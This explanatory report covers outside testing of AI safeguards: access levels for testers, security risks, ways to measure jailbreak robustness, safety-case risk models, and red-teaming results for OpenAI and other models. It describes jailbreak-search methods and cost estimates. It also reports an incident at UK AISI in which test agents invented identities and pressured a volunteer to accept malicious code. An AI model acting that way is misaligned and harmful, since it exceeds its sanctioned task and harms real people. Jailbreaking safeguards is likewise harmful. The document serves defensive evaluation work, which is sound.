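The table below compares three joint tests of safeguards with Google's external testing of Gemini 2.5 Pro. One entry comes from a separate exercise in July 2026, when UK AISI tested the hacking ability of several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol with its cyber classifiers off (AISI, *Incident Report*, 2026). "Not reported" means the accounts of the testing don't mention that kind of access, though the company may have granted it.

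| Kind of access | Anthropic to CAISI and UK AISI, 2025 | OpenAI to UK AISI, 2025 | OpenAI to outside testers of GPT-5.6, 2026 | Google to outside testers of Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguard prototypes | Several early versions | Yes | Pre-release safeguards | Not reported |
| Helpful-only model | Yes | Yes | Not reported | No |
| Layers switched off | From none to all | Selected layers | Cyber classifiers, in UK AISI's hacking tests | Safety filters |
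| Policy and design documents | Both, with known vulnerabilities | Both | Exact policy wording, for UK AISI | Not reported |
| Live classifier output | Scores | Not reported | Labels | Not reported |
| Monitor's written reasoning | Not reported | Yes | Yes | Not reported |
| Exemption from bans | Not reported | Yes | Not reported | Not reported |

Google's column is short partly because its testers were looking for dangerous abilities and behaviour in the model rather than measuring a safeguard stack. They had black-box access with the safety filters off, and the longest continuous access any of them had lasted between three and five weeks. Having the filters off added little, because ordinary users of AI Studio, Google's tool for software developers, could turn down the same filters.

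Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (November 2025) described a similar programme for the company's next major model. Specialist groups chose their own methods and tested an earlier version similar to the final one. Google concluded from its own evaluations that the model's capabilities had not materially changed since then. That may be enough for a capability test, but a test of safeguards also depends on whether the filters and monitors have changed.

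Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety* page, which lists an April 2026 version of its safety framework, says the company will involve external parties "where required or appropriate". This policy gives the company wide discretion. Its partnership with UK AISI and its 2026 agreement with CAISI may go further in practice.

xAI told the Future of Life Institute that its deepest outside access was to a helpful-only or base model, meaning one without safety training or filters. On paper that is more than Google gave, but xAI did not name the testers. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, reported the same depth of access with no limit on queries. For Meta's Llama 4, the institute found no mention of external testing before release. Anyone can download Llama 4 and inspect it, but the download does not include the monitors that Meta may run around its own products. These are the companies' practices as of late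 2025, and mostly as the companies themselves described them.

### How much access is enough?

In 2024, Casper and colleagues made the best-known case against relying on black-box access, which was almost the only kind used in the known outside audits of leading proprietary models at the time. A model accepts so many possible inputs that testers can try only a tiny fraction of them, so they can find failures but can't rule out others, however many queries they run. The result also depends heavily on which inputs they think of, and a developer who knows the test inputs can correct the model's responses to them without fixing the underlying fault.

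White-box access, which lets testers inspect and change a model's internals, allows stronger attacks. A program can use the internals to calculate, rather than guess, which small changes to an input make a harmful output more likely. Testers can also alter the model's internal state directly. If the model withstands that, they have more reason to believe it will withstand unusual inputs too. They can also train the model further on their own examples, which is called fine-tuning, to see whether it still has harmful abilities that it normally refuses to use.

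*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit needs at least black-box access, because this provides concrete evidence of how the system will behave in practice. The same black-box test works on any model, however it was built, and carries fewer risks than deeper access. The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, since neither claims that black-box access is enough for every purpose.

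The case for white-box access is weaker for jailbreak defences than for AI audits in general. Much of the evidence comes from image models, where a program can adjust each pixel gradually. Text is harder to adjust this way, and Casper and colleagues acknowledge that attacks written or guided by people are among the most effective against language models. Charnock and colleagues say that outside evaluators have not yet tried white-box testing on closed models. Casper and colleagues' point about studying filters separately has better support, because Anthropic and OpenAI have both provided ways to do this without sharing the model's weights.

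Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels, each including everything in the one before. They match these levels to three standards in the EU code, which requires "appropriate" access without defining it precisely.

| Level | Access to the model and its filters | Information about safeguards | Time | Standard in the EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, black-box | Queries before release, helpful-only versions, the model's written reasoning, filters on or off | List of safeguards, their design and performance figures | At least 20 business days | Best practice |
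| AL2, grey-box | Fine-tuning, output probabilities, classifier responses | Same as AL1 | At least 20 business days | State of the art |
| AL3, white-box | Full access to internal signals, and to classifiers separately from the model | Filter thresholds, safety training data, results of internal safeguard tests | More than 20 business days | More innovative |

They suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for significant jumps in capability, and AL3 when a release decision depends on the result. They consider AL2 clearly feasible for leading companies today.

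Even AL1 gives testers far more access than an ordinary user has, including a model without refusals. The levels also suit capability tests better than safeguard tests. UK AISI had what OpenAI calls "grey box" access to GPT-5.6, which consisted of information about the safeguards. A team could have all of that information without seeing anything inside the main model.

A 2026 report from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, uses the same three levels as Charnock and colleagues but places system prompts and the model's raw reasoning in AL2 instead of AL1. If a developer reports only a level, readers therefore can't be sure what access its testers had. Casper and colleagues want audits to disclose the access and methods used, and a list of what the testers received would do this better than a level.

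### The case for limits

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a RUSI report by Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), covers the security risks of tester access in the most detail. Google supported the project, which drew on 39 experts, some of them from AI companies. The central table rates as low, medium or high how much each kind of access contributes to dangers such as model theft, accidental leaks and stolen passwords. The report calls these ratings indicative. The report covers private evaluators and researchers, not government testers.

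Permission to modify a model's internals gets the worst risk ratings, because an intruder could remove the model's safety controls or plant a hidden fault that affects every later user. Sending queries and reading answers is rated among the safest kinds of access, but its jailbreak risk is still rated high. That rating matters little in a safeguard test, because testers are given access to find jailbreaks. Access to evaluation results is rated high-risk for accidental exposure, and leaked results would show attackers which weaknesses the developer knew about.

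The table has no separate entry for a helpful-only model. If testers reach one through an ordinary connection, their access counts as queries, which are rated only medium for use in real attacks. That rating seems too low for a model that refuses nothing. Charnock and colleagues give the example of a malicious evaluator who uses a helpful-only model to carry out a cyberattack, and the evaluator would not have to steal anything to do so.

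Leaked information about safeguards is a more ordinary danger. Policy texts, classifier scores and successful attacks would all save an attacker work. Evaluators who test several companies might also unintentionally carry one company's methods to another. A leaked weakness loses most of its value once the developer repairs it, but the leak of a model is permanent. In February 2023, Meta distributed its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full model, including its weights, soon appeared on a public file-sharing network. Hurel and colleagues acknowledge that some of the threats in their RUSI report are hypothetical.

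Testing can also cause harm when nobody leaks or steals anything. Hurel and colleagues focused on risks from human action and largely set aside the possibility that a model would misbehave on its own. Two months after their report, models did so at UK AISI during tests of AI agents against simulated computer networks. The developers' cyber classifiers were off, and the agents had internet access so that they could download tools. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. One invented several identities and tried to pressure a volunteer into accepting malicious code for a public software project, but the volunteer refused. UK AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

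The testers had given the agents a way onto the internet, so the agents did not break out of their isolated environment. Staff stopped the runs within about an hour of discovering the problem, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier. The alert came from general security monitoring, because the test itself had no live monitoring. UK AISI now requires a justification for internet access, and is adding finer network controls and live monitoring. Many jailbreak tests need no internet connection, since a tester can check whether a monitor blocks a biology question without one, but long cyber tasks are harder to contain while keeping them realistic.

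### Containing the risks

Developers can provide most of the access that safeguard testers use while keeping the weights on their own computers. Casper and colleagues propose extending this to deeper access, through an interface that lets auditors run their own analyses on the model but not copy it. Auditors could first develop the analyses on a mock version. The interface would need careful design, because some internal signals would let a tester reconstruct parts of the model.

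Auditors with full white-box access could work in a secure room at the company. The International Atomic Energy Agency already inspects nuclear facilities on site, with more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries. Confidentiality agreements and conflict-of-interest rules, both standard in financial auditing, would add legal penalties for leaks. Casper and colleagues suggest that employees may be more likely than auditors to leak information, because AI companies regularly recruit from one another.

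Hurel and colleagues recommend more routine controls, such as limiting connections to the agreed task, setting passwords to expire automatically, running background checks and destroying data afterwards. These cost little and would prevent some of the more likely failures, such as an account that still works months after a test ends.

Hurel and colleagues advise logging and reviewing evaluators' sessions, which would help to expose a thief or a dishonest tester. But the EU code forbids companies to store or analyse test inputs and outputs without the evaluators' permission, according to the Future of Life Institute, and UK AISI asks developers not to log its tests. A partial solution is to record who connected, when, and what kind of operation they ran, but not their prompts. This record could expose a stolen account, but would be much less likely to reveal that an authorised tester was misusing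 a helpful-only model.

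## How is the strength of a defence turned into a number?

A developer can't judge from a list of successful jailbreaks whether a defence is stronger than the previous version or strong enough to release. Testers therefore use counts, such as the number of successful attacks, hours or dollars spent, or alarms triggered. Each count leaves something out, so two competent teams can attack the same system and publish numbers that seem to contradict each other.

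### Attack success rates

The attack success rate is the number of successful attempts divided by the total number of attempts. *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreak research, adds separate measures of how consistently an attack works across prompts, whether it transfers to other settings, and how much overhead it involves. These are useful because the same success rate can describe very different situations. Suppose testers send ten prohibited requests ten times each and get ten harmful answers. The success rate is 10% whether all ten answers come from one request or each request succeeds once. But the share of requests that succeed at least once is 10% in the first case and 100% in the second, where an attacker who keeps trying gets an answer to every request.

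The rate also needs a baseline, because models answer some prohibited requests without any attack. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), from an AI engineering consortium, describes a paired design in which testers send each prompt in plain form and again after applying a known jailbreak technique. If 15% of the plain prompts and 20% of the altered ones succeed, the jailbreak adds only five percentage points, and the developer's bigger problem is that the model answers prohibited requests without a jailbreak.

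Each answer must also be graded as a success or a failure, and when there are thousands, a language model usually does the grading. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, the paper behind FAR.AI's ranking, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) checked their automated grader against 600 answers labelled by people. After rechecking the disagreements, they found that the grader had counted 2.3% of the harmless answers as jailbreaks and missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks, including 20 of the 60 in biology.

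Misses on that scale matter when a result depends on a threshold. Timm and colleagues call an attack universal in a domain if it succeeds on at least 75% of the domain's 72 requests. If the grader missed a third of successes at random, an attack that worked on every biology request would score about 67% and not count as universal. The misses can't have been that evenly spread, since the team found ten universal biology jailbreaks for an older model, xAI's Grok 4.3. Still, finding no universal jailbreaks in biology is weaker evidence than finding none in cybersecurity, where the grader missed 11% of successes. Timm and colleagues acknowledge the missed jailbreaks but argue they don't change the comparison between models.

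### The share of requests one attack unlocks

To test whether a jailbreak is universal, testers try the same attack on different requests. They must decide how good an answer has to be to count and how many answers have to count. Cunningham and colleagues used eight target requests and counted an answer if it scored at least half as much as an unprotected model's answer. An attack that got exactly half of the unprotected model's score on all eight requests would therefore be labelled universal, just like one that got the full score. Readers would learn much more if the eight scores were published than they do from the label.

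With only eight requests, a weak attack can also pass by luck. If success on five of the eight were enough, an attack with a 40% chance on each request would qualify about 17% of the time, so an automated search through hundreds of weak attacks would produce many apparent universal jailbreaks. Timm and colleagues therefore used eight requests per domain only as a first screen. Attacks that passed were tested on 24 different requests, and those that passed again were tested on the full 72. For their cost estimates, they calculated that an attacker would need about 103 requests to tell an attack that works 85% of the time from one that works 75% of the time, with a 5% risk of wrongly accepting the weaker attack and an 80% chance of recognising the stronger one.

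### Ten minutes and seven hours

Since developers expect some universal jailbreaks to exist, the effort needed to find one is often more informative than whether testers succeeded. The most quoted figures come from UK AISI's tests of two leading systems released six months apart. Both tests concerned biological misuse, and the resulting attacks performed similarly. The first attack took an expert about 10 minutes to find, and the second took over 7 hours, roughly 40 times as long.

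Davies (2025), the head of the institute's red team, calls attack time "a pretty rough metric" in the talk *State of Jailbreaks*. An illustrative calculation, not published by UK AISI, shows how rough a single timing can be. If an expert has the same chance of finding a jailbreak in every hour of work, search times follow an exponential distribution, in which the chance of a search lasting longer than *t* hours is e^(−t/μ), where μ is the mean. A single jailbreak found after 7 hours is then consistent, at 95% confidence, with any mean from about 1.9 hours (7 ÷ 3.69) to about 277 hours (7 ÷ 0.0253).

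The comparison between the two systems is just as uncertain. The observed ratio is 42, and if both times are exponentially distributed, the 95% range for the ratio of the means runs from about 1.1 (42 ÷ 39) to about 1,600 (42 × 39). The second system was probably harder to break, but two timings give almost no information about how much harder. Ten independent finds averaging seven hours would narrow the range for the second system's mean time to between about 4 and 15 hours. Independent finds are hard to get because a team that has broken a system once knows where to look the next time.

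The assumption of a constant chance per hour also fits the first test poorly, because the expert found and applied an attack that was already public. The 10 minutes exclude the time the attack's inventor spent on it, while the 7 hours include developing a new one. One argument for the comparison is that a real attacker could also have used the public attack, so 10 minutes was a fair measure of how exposed the first system was. By the same reasoning, publishing the second jailbreak would cut the time needed to break that system from hours to minutes, even if the defence stayed the same.

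The hours needed to develop an attack also depend on who develops it. UK AISI expects that a novice would need far longer than its experts to develop a similar attack. An expert may use software and habits built up over years, and the total doesn't include that time. Participants in the bounty that Cunningham and colleagues ran reported their own development times.

The figures should also include searches that fail. If a team gives up after 30 hours, leaving the result out makes the defence look weaker than it is, but recording 30 hours as the time taken to find a jailbreak is also wrong. Medical researchers have the same problem with patients who are still alive when a study ends, and they handle it with survival analysis. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) applies this method to AI agents, counting the attack strategies tried before the first success. The survival curve shows the probability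 that testers have still not found a jailbreak after a given number of strategies. Two systems can have the same final success rate, with 80% of attacks succeeding within ten strategies, but very different curves if one usually falls to the first strategy and the other to the tenth.

### Dollars instead of hours

An automated search uses little human time, so Timm and colleagues estimate its cost in dollars. They imagine an attacker who works through a pool of candidate attacks in random order, tests each on eight requests, and runs the full test of about 103 requests only on those that succeed on at least half. In simplified form:

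cost = price per attempt × average attempts per candidate × number of candidates tried

If an attempt costs 2 cents, 5% of candidates pass the screen and one candidate in 100 is universal, the attacker makes an average of 12.75 attempts per candidate (8 + 0.05 × 95) and spends about $26 to find a universal one. Without the screen, the attacker would spend $206. The full formula also corrects for near-duplicates, since ten versions of one trick are a single weakness.

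The estimate therefore depends heavily on the assumed attacker. For chemical requests to Grok 4.5, it is $102 with the screen and $719 without the screen. When Timm and colleagues varied this and other assumptions, the dollar amounts changed but the ranking of the models stayed the same. They also assume that the attacker already has their software, so the figures are more useful for comparing models than as actual prices.

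When the search finds nothing, the team reports a lower limit of $14,200. This is based on a statistical rule that if none of *n* randomly chosen candidates works, one can be 95% confident that at most about 3/*n* of the pool does. The limit covers only attacks like those in the pool, and the team left out attacks that adapt to the target's responses. GPT-5.6 Sol received the $14,200 limit in every domain. Yet OpenAI reports that UK AISI, with live feedback from the classifiers, found universal cyber jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of testing up to launch, often within hours. The two results describe attackers with very different methods and information, so they don't conflict.

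### Flags raised along the way

A jailbreak that avoids detection once finished may still have set off many flags during development, because each failed attempt can trigger a monitor. Enough flags can get an attacker's account banned. Testers who are exempt from bans can still count the flags to estimate how many accounts a real attacker would have needed. For example, if the developer bans an account after five flags and developing an attack set off 60, the attacker would have needed about 12 accounts. UK AISI's testers set off many flags in their 2025 work with OpenAI, but OpenAI did not publish a count that would allow this calculation.

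The measure applies only to the person who develops the attack on the live system. Someone who copies or buys a finished jailbreak may raise no flags. An attacker can also do some of the development on another model and switch to the real target late in the process. A flag matters only if the AI developer acts on it, so a count of flags needs to be reported with the ban threshold and the usual delay before the developer acts.

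### Capability kept under attack

Defenders have had some reason to hope that convoluted jailbreaks would make a model much less useful. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Anthropic measured this loss with 28 jailbreaks and five multiple-choice science benchmarks. Most of the jailbreaks came from experienced red-teamers, including government testers. For each jailbreak and benchmark, the team tried ten ways of asking the questions and kept the best score, as a determined attacker would.

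The loss from a jailbreak is the drop in accuracy as a share of the accuracy without it. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, lost 33.1% on average. Claude Opus 4.6, a much more capable one, lost 7.7% at maximum thinking effort. Opus 4.6 lost only 2% under the strongest automated attack, which got 92% to 100% of 25 harmful biology prompts past the filter on the three models with Anthropic's classifiers. Zhu and colleagues conclude that a developer's argument for safety should not rely on jailbreaks making the model less capable.

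The jailbreaks reduced performance more on reasoning than on recalling facts, which the average doesn't show. Across all the models, the loss was 12.0% on the benchmark that needed the least reasoning and 21.8% on the one that needed the most. In a preliminary test on an agentic task, in which the model takes a series of actions, a subset of the jailbreaks reduced the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 by an average of 40%. The benchmarks contain ordinary science questions rather than requests for weapons, so they measure whether the model stays capable under attack, not whether a particular harmful answer is correct.

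A jailbreak is useful to an attacker only if it gets past the classifier and leaves the model able to answer well. Some of the complex attacks in the study got between 52% and 92% of harmful prompts past the classifier but reduced the model's accuracy by about a third. Measuring only how often prompts get through would overrate these attacks, and measuring only the model's capability would overrate attacks that the classifier nearly always blocks.

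### The cost in refused requests

A system that refuses every request would score perfectly on all the measures so far, so any robustness figure needs to be accompanied by the rate at which the system wrongly refuses legitimate requests. OpenAI reports both for its models' trained refusals in biology. Between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, wrongful refusals of low-risk requests fell from 8.3% to 1.1%, while unsafe responses to the most severe requests rose from 4.2% to 5.7%.

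In cybersecurity, by contrast, Sol's safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models. OpenAI accepts that this gets in the way of some legitimate users, who can retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model.

Error rates can also mislead because harmful requests are rare. Suppose 10 requests in a million are harmful, and a monitor catches nine of them while wrongly blocking 0.1% of the rest. It would block about 1,000 legitimate requests to stop nine harmful ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much damage the nine could do and who sent the 1,000 legitimate ones. If most came from vaccine researchers or network defenders, the people with the best reasons to use the system will find it useless, even though the average refusal rate across all users is tiny.

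### OpenAI's CyberGym test

OpenAI's automated test of GPT-5.6 Sol measures evasion and capability together, as the amount of work an attacker could get done. The company first searched for universal jailbreaks with several automated methods, using more than 700,000 hours of computing on processors equivalent to Nvidia's A100. It then tested the best jailbreak it had found on CyberGym, where a task can involve hundreds of tool calls, such as running a command or reading a file.

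| Jailbreak | Blocking by safeguards | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | Off | 83.6% |
| Best one found | Off | 83.0% |
| Best one found | On, before repairs | 10.0% |
| Best one found | On, after repairs | 0% |

The jailbreak itself barely reduced the model's performance, so the drop from 83.0% to 10.0% is the effect of the safeguards, which prevented 88% of the successes the attack would otherwise have had. Another run with blocking on and no jailbreak would help interpret the 10.0% by showing how many tasks the safeguards let through anyway.

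The safeguards could have cut the completion rate by 88%, from 83% to 10%, while stopping far fewer than 88% of harmful steps. If a task takes 200 tool calls and a single block ends it, a safeguard that stops just over 1% of calls at random is enough to produce that drop (0.83 × 0.9895²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.10). The same safeguard would let through almost 99% of requests for help with a single step. Results on long tasks are therefore a good guide to whether an attacker can hand over a whole operation to the model, but a poor guide to whether a skilled intruder can get help with the one difficult part.

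The final 0% applies only to this jailbreak, and OpenAI itself words it as 0% "for this attack". OpenAI used what it had learned from the jailbreak to strengthen the safeguards, then ran the same jailbreak again. The result confirms that the repair worked, but it does not estimate how often the next attack will succeed. Around the launch, OpenAI reproduced and mitigated the specific jailbreaks that UK AISI had reported, but UK AISI still expected further red-teaming to find similar ones.

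### Old attacks and fresh attacks

A retest needs the old attacks to check whether the repair stopped the attacks it was meant to stop. Running them again after every later update also shows whether a change has reopened the vulnerability. This takes little work because nobody has to invent anything, but old attacks tend to exaggerate progress. Timm and colleagues expected exact copies of public jailbreaks to work less well because companies patch them, so they wrote new versions based on the same ideas.

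Edited versions of a reported attack are a useful intermediate test. If the original now fails every time but slight variations succeed 30% of the time, the developer has taught the system to recognise the original's text. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, suggest making several variations of each jailbreak and giving each to a different tester, who tries to keep it working as the developer patches the system.

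Fresh attacks measure how hard the repaired system is to break for someone who isn't limited to the old route, which is what a developer most wants to know. For a fair comparison, the testers need the same time and access as in the earlier round, and attacks that the developer has not trained on. Testers can hold back some of what they find until after the retest, although this leaves a known weakness open for longer. In the evaluation that Clymer and colleagues describe, the developer may use the red team's attacks for the same routine patching that would follow a real attack, but for no other training.

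The retest should also include harmless requests. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* warns that a developer may train a system to reject prompts that have the features of a jailbreak, even when the request inside is benign. To detect this, testers can put a harmless question in the same format as the attack. If the system refuses that too, it has learned to recognise the format and may miss the original harmful request in a different format.

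### Five principles for an evaluation

None of these measures comes with a pass mark. In February 2025, the UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* set out five steps for using measurements to reach a decision.

1. The developer states what the safeguards must achieve, against whom, and under what assumptions. A usage rule that forbids cyberattacks becomes a requirement that the safeguards prevent users from carrying them out with the model.
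2. It lists the safeguards it plans to use. Some stop a user from getting harmful output, some keep dangerous people from using the system at all, and some, such as a programme for finding and fixing new jailbreaks, keep the others working over time.
3. It gathers evidence that they are sufficient, from red-teaming, fixed test sets and automated attacks. Third parties should either produce some of this evidence or assess what the developer has produced.
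4. It plans regular reassessment, because new jailbreaks can weaken a defence that was adequate at launch.
5. It decides whether the evidence and the plan together justify the claim made in the first step, and shares the reasoning with outsiders for criticism.

The first step has to precede the others for the same reason that UK AISI preregisters its own tests. If a developer has already written that a novice with a few weeks to spare must not be able to get sustained help, it has to explain why seven hours of expert effort are enough. UK AISI also recommends that developers consider publishing their reasoning, with redactions where necessary. The five steps set no numerical thresholds, so two companies could follow them all and accept very different risks.

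### From red-team hours to an estimate of risk

Three months later, the UK AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* addressed the missing question of what thresholds would correspond to a given level of risk. It introduced work by Clymer and colleagues, a collaboration between the institute and researchers elsewhere. They wrote a safety case for a hypothetical AI assistant. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Its main claim here is that the assistant, with its safeguards, does not add more than a set amount of expected harm.

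The attackers of concern are novices with less than $30,000 who spend more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. Experts write a set of requests that such a person would need answered. Paid red-teamers then try to get the model to answer them, and the developer records how many requests each red-teamer has had answered after each hour of work. Each answer scores between 0 and 1, where 1 means it is as helpful as an unprotected model's. The result for each red-teamer is a curve over the hours worked, rather than a single time taken to find a jailbreak.

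Bans would constantly interrupt this work, so the developer lets the main red-teamers keep their accounts and tells them when they would have lost them. A separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks, and the developer adds that time to the main team's total for each ban. If an attack took 7 hours and would have led to 12 bans, and each new account takes 5 hours, the adjusted total is 7 + (12 × 5) = 67 hours.

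The developer then puts the curves into what Clymer and colleagues call an uplift model. It needs an estimate of the number of attempts per year, *a*, and the damage from each success, *D*. It also needs the chance of success, *p(t)*, for someone who spends time *t* on an attempt, and the distribution of how long people are willing to spend, *f(t)*. The expected annual damage is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

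The developer calculates this once for a world without the assistant and once for a world with the protected assistant. The difference is the risk the assistant adds. (The paper's formula for the world without the assistant contains the success curve for an unprotected assistant, apparently a misprint, since its definitions include a separate curve for that case.)

In this calculation, safeguards add to the time an attacker needs. An attacker who needs *r* answers and can use *Q* answers a week would take *r/Q* weeks with an unprotected assistant. With safeguards, the same progress takes *r/Q + E(r)* weeks, where *E(r)* is the time spent evading them.

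Suppose, for illustration, that there are 10 attempts a year, each success causes $1 billion of damage, and every attacker gives up after 14 weeks. Suppose also that an unprotected assistant would answer 20 useful requests a week.

| Situation | Useful weeks out of 14 | Chance of success | Expected annual damage | Added by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | – | 1% | $100 million | – |
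| No safeguards | 14 | 5% | $500 million | $400 million |
| One week of evasion per 50 requests | 10 | 3% | $300 million | $200 million |
| One week of evasion per 20 requests | 7 | 1.5% | $150 million | $50 million |

In the third row, 10 weeks of useful work involve 200 requests, and getting those requests past the safeguards takes the other 4 weeks. If the developer had set its limit at $100 million of added damage, the version in this row would fail and the one in the last row would pass.

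In the same example, if a jailbreak takes seven hours to develop and then works indefinitely, the attacker loses less than a fifth of a 40-hour week and keeps nearly all of the 14 useful weeks. The added risk stays close to $400 million, even though the defence might take 40 times as long to break as its predecessor. If the developer instead detects and patches each jailbreak after three answers, and every replacement takes another seven hours, the attacker gets only about six and a half useful weeks, slightly fewer than in the last row. Most of the protection comes from the speed of the repairs, which depend on the developer noticing the jailbreak.

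For that reason, Clymer and colleagues want the red team to keep working after release, and the developer to fix any dangerous weakness within a month. They tested whether a month was fast enough by simulating a universal jailbreak that suddenly defeats all the safeguards. With their example settings, the risk took three months to cross the limit, because novices need time to use the new help. The simulation assumes that news of the jailbreak doesn't lead more people to try, which seems optimistic for an attack that spreads on social media.

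Clymer and colleagues describe the model as "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters". Nobody has good data on how many people attempt such attacks or how long they persist, and a tenfold error in either would outweigh the difference between two defences. The model also assumes that attackers keep using the assistant no matter how long evasion takes, so if the defence is strong enough, the estimated risk can be lower with the assistant than without it. In practice, such an attacker would give up and use other sources.

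The approach suits slow projects that need many answers, such as developing a biological weapon. It works badly for harms that take days or need only a few requests, because an attacker could do the damage before the developer responds. Much of cybersecurity may fall into that group, where a developer would need evidence that attackers rarely get even one dangerous answer.

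## What have joint evaluations found?

In December 2025, UK AISI reported that it had found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards it had tested. The jailbroken models gave prohibited answers that were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards. The institute had studied more than 30 leading models since 2023, but it did not say how many of them it had tried to jailbreak. It also did not name the models or their developers, because it wanted to describe trends rather than compare companies.

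### Differences between developers and harm areas

UK AISI also measured how long its experts needed to find a strong universal jailbreak. For biological misuse, this took about 30 minutes on one recent model and about 5 hours on another from a different developer. Within a single model, finding a jailbreak took about 5 hours for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for requests outside biology. A reported jailbreak time therefore means little without the harm area.

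Chance could account for some of these gaps, which include factors of 10 and 30. When each system is timed only once, as in the comparison of 10 minutes with 7 hours, the times must differ by a factor of about 39 to give 95% confidence that the systems differ. The kind of attack that works is better evidence of a difference than the time it takes. AISI found that some recent systems fell to basic jailbreaks that were already widely available, while others took specialists many hours.

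The institute attributes the differences mainly to how much effort each company has spent on building and testing its defences, and to which products get the best ones. Some safeguards also cover only one kind of harm, so a monitor built to recognise dangerous biology may do nothing about malware. Biology may also be easier to defend, because fewer people have a harmless reason to ask the most dangerous questions, so the developer can block more of these questions without hurting legitimate users. Coverage had gaps even within a single harm area, and models answered some malicious requests without any jailbreak.

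UK AISI tested whether more capable models are better at resisting attacks by comparing models' scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, with their resistance to attacks from a public competition it had run with the security company Gray Swan. Capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). A more capable model can even be easier to attack if its monitor is weaker and cannot interpret everything the model can.

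Models with downloadable weights were among the quickest to break. Anyone who runs such a model can easily remove its refusals and leave out the monitors. Joint red-teaming can inform the decision to release an open model, but the developer cannot use later findings to patch copies that people already have.

In February 2026, UK AISI reported that an automated attack had produced universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

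### GPT-5.5: a jailbreak in six hours

Outside testers examined the safeguards of four successive OpenAI flagship models in 2026, from GPT-5.5 in April to GPT-6.2 Astra in November. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), UK AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 with six hours of expert work. The jailbreak produced prohibited content for every malicious cyber query OpenAI had supplied, including in multi-turn agentic tasks.

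OpenAI then made several changes to the safeguard stack, but a configuration fault in the version UK AISI received kept the team from checking whether the final safeguards worked. *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, from dig.watch, reports that the institute gave the same account, so both sides have confirmed the jailbreak and that UK AISI could not verify the final safeguards. UK AISI's last clear result on GPT-5.5 is therefore a successful attack, and the institute could not say whether the changes would have stopped it.

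OpenAI reports that the same model's defences held up better against other outside red-teamers. For the biology tests, OpenAI supplied some of the prompts and scoring rules, while experts wrote others and matched them to the company's list of biological risks. Sustained expert jailbreaking got past the model's trained refusals, but the safety reasoner detected the high-priority attacks. In its launch configuration, the stack blocked all the high-severity jailbreaks that these campaigns had identified and verified. OpenAI reports the same outcome for the outside cyber campaigns.

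Those results come from retesting known attacks, so they don't indicate how long it would take to find the next vulnerability. UK AISI's figure of six hours is an estimate of that time, but it applies to the version before the repairs.

### GPT-5.6: every finding repaired, and more to find

Starting on June 3, 2026, four private firms searched for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 in cybersecurity and biology. An attack passed the first screen if it produced prohibited output on several examples. The next stage used longer tests such as CyberGym and ExploitBench, which measures how well a model can turn known software flaws into working exploits. OpenAI considers attacks that work throughout a long agentic task the most important to block. It reports that it mitigated all of the firms' findings before launch.

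UK AISI's results sound much worse. The institute attacked the cyber safeguards over several rounds while OpenAI improved them, and it found universal jailbreaks in every round, often within hours. Some got the model to carry out long tasks in finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits. The jailbreaks also didn't appear to lower the model's scores on public hacking benchmarks, so an attacker would have lost little of the model's hacking ability by using them.

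Both accounts can be true, because OpenAI's statement about the firms concerns attacks already found, while UK AISI's result shows how easily a skilled team could find another. A developer can repair every reported jailbreak and still face a new one in the next round, as UK AISI expected here. OpenAI is also more cautious about UK AISI's jailbreaks, saying only that it had "worked to reproduce and mitigate" them by launch.

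Comparing what two teams find in the same system could help estimate how many attacks remain. Ecologists use this method to count animals. Suppose, for illustration, that the firms found 12 universal jailbreaks and UK AISI found 8, with 2 appearing on both lists. If the searches were independent, the firms' finding 2 of UK AISI's 8 would suggest that they had found about a quarter of all the jailbreaks, so the total would be about 48. Together the teams would know of 18, leaving about 30 undiscovered. The true total would probably be higher, because both teams are likely to find the easy ones first. OpenAI has not published the number of jailbreaks or the overlap between the teams, so outsiders cannot make the real calculation.

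Anthropic had a similar experience in 2025, when government testers kept finding vulnerabilities in successive versions of its classifiers.

### GPT-6 Astra: no qualifying jailbreak from outside

Four private organisations also tested GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. According to OpenAI, none of them found a jailbreak that met its severity criteria. To meet them, a jailbreak had to obtain behaviour that OpenAI's policies should block and leave the model able to do the task well. OpenAI used ExploitBench to judge the second condition for cyber jailbreaks.

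ExploitBench is a good choice of benchmark for this model. Two days before the launch, OpenAI reported that Astra scored 100% on it under the looser restrictions allowed to vetted defenders. If a jailbroken Astra fails at ExploitBench, the cause must therefore be the safeguards or damage from the jailbreak itself. But OpenAI does not say how severe an attack had to be to count, or how long the firms worked. The firms may have found weaker attacks that did not count.

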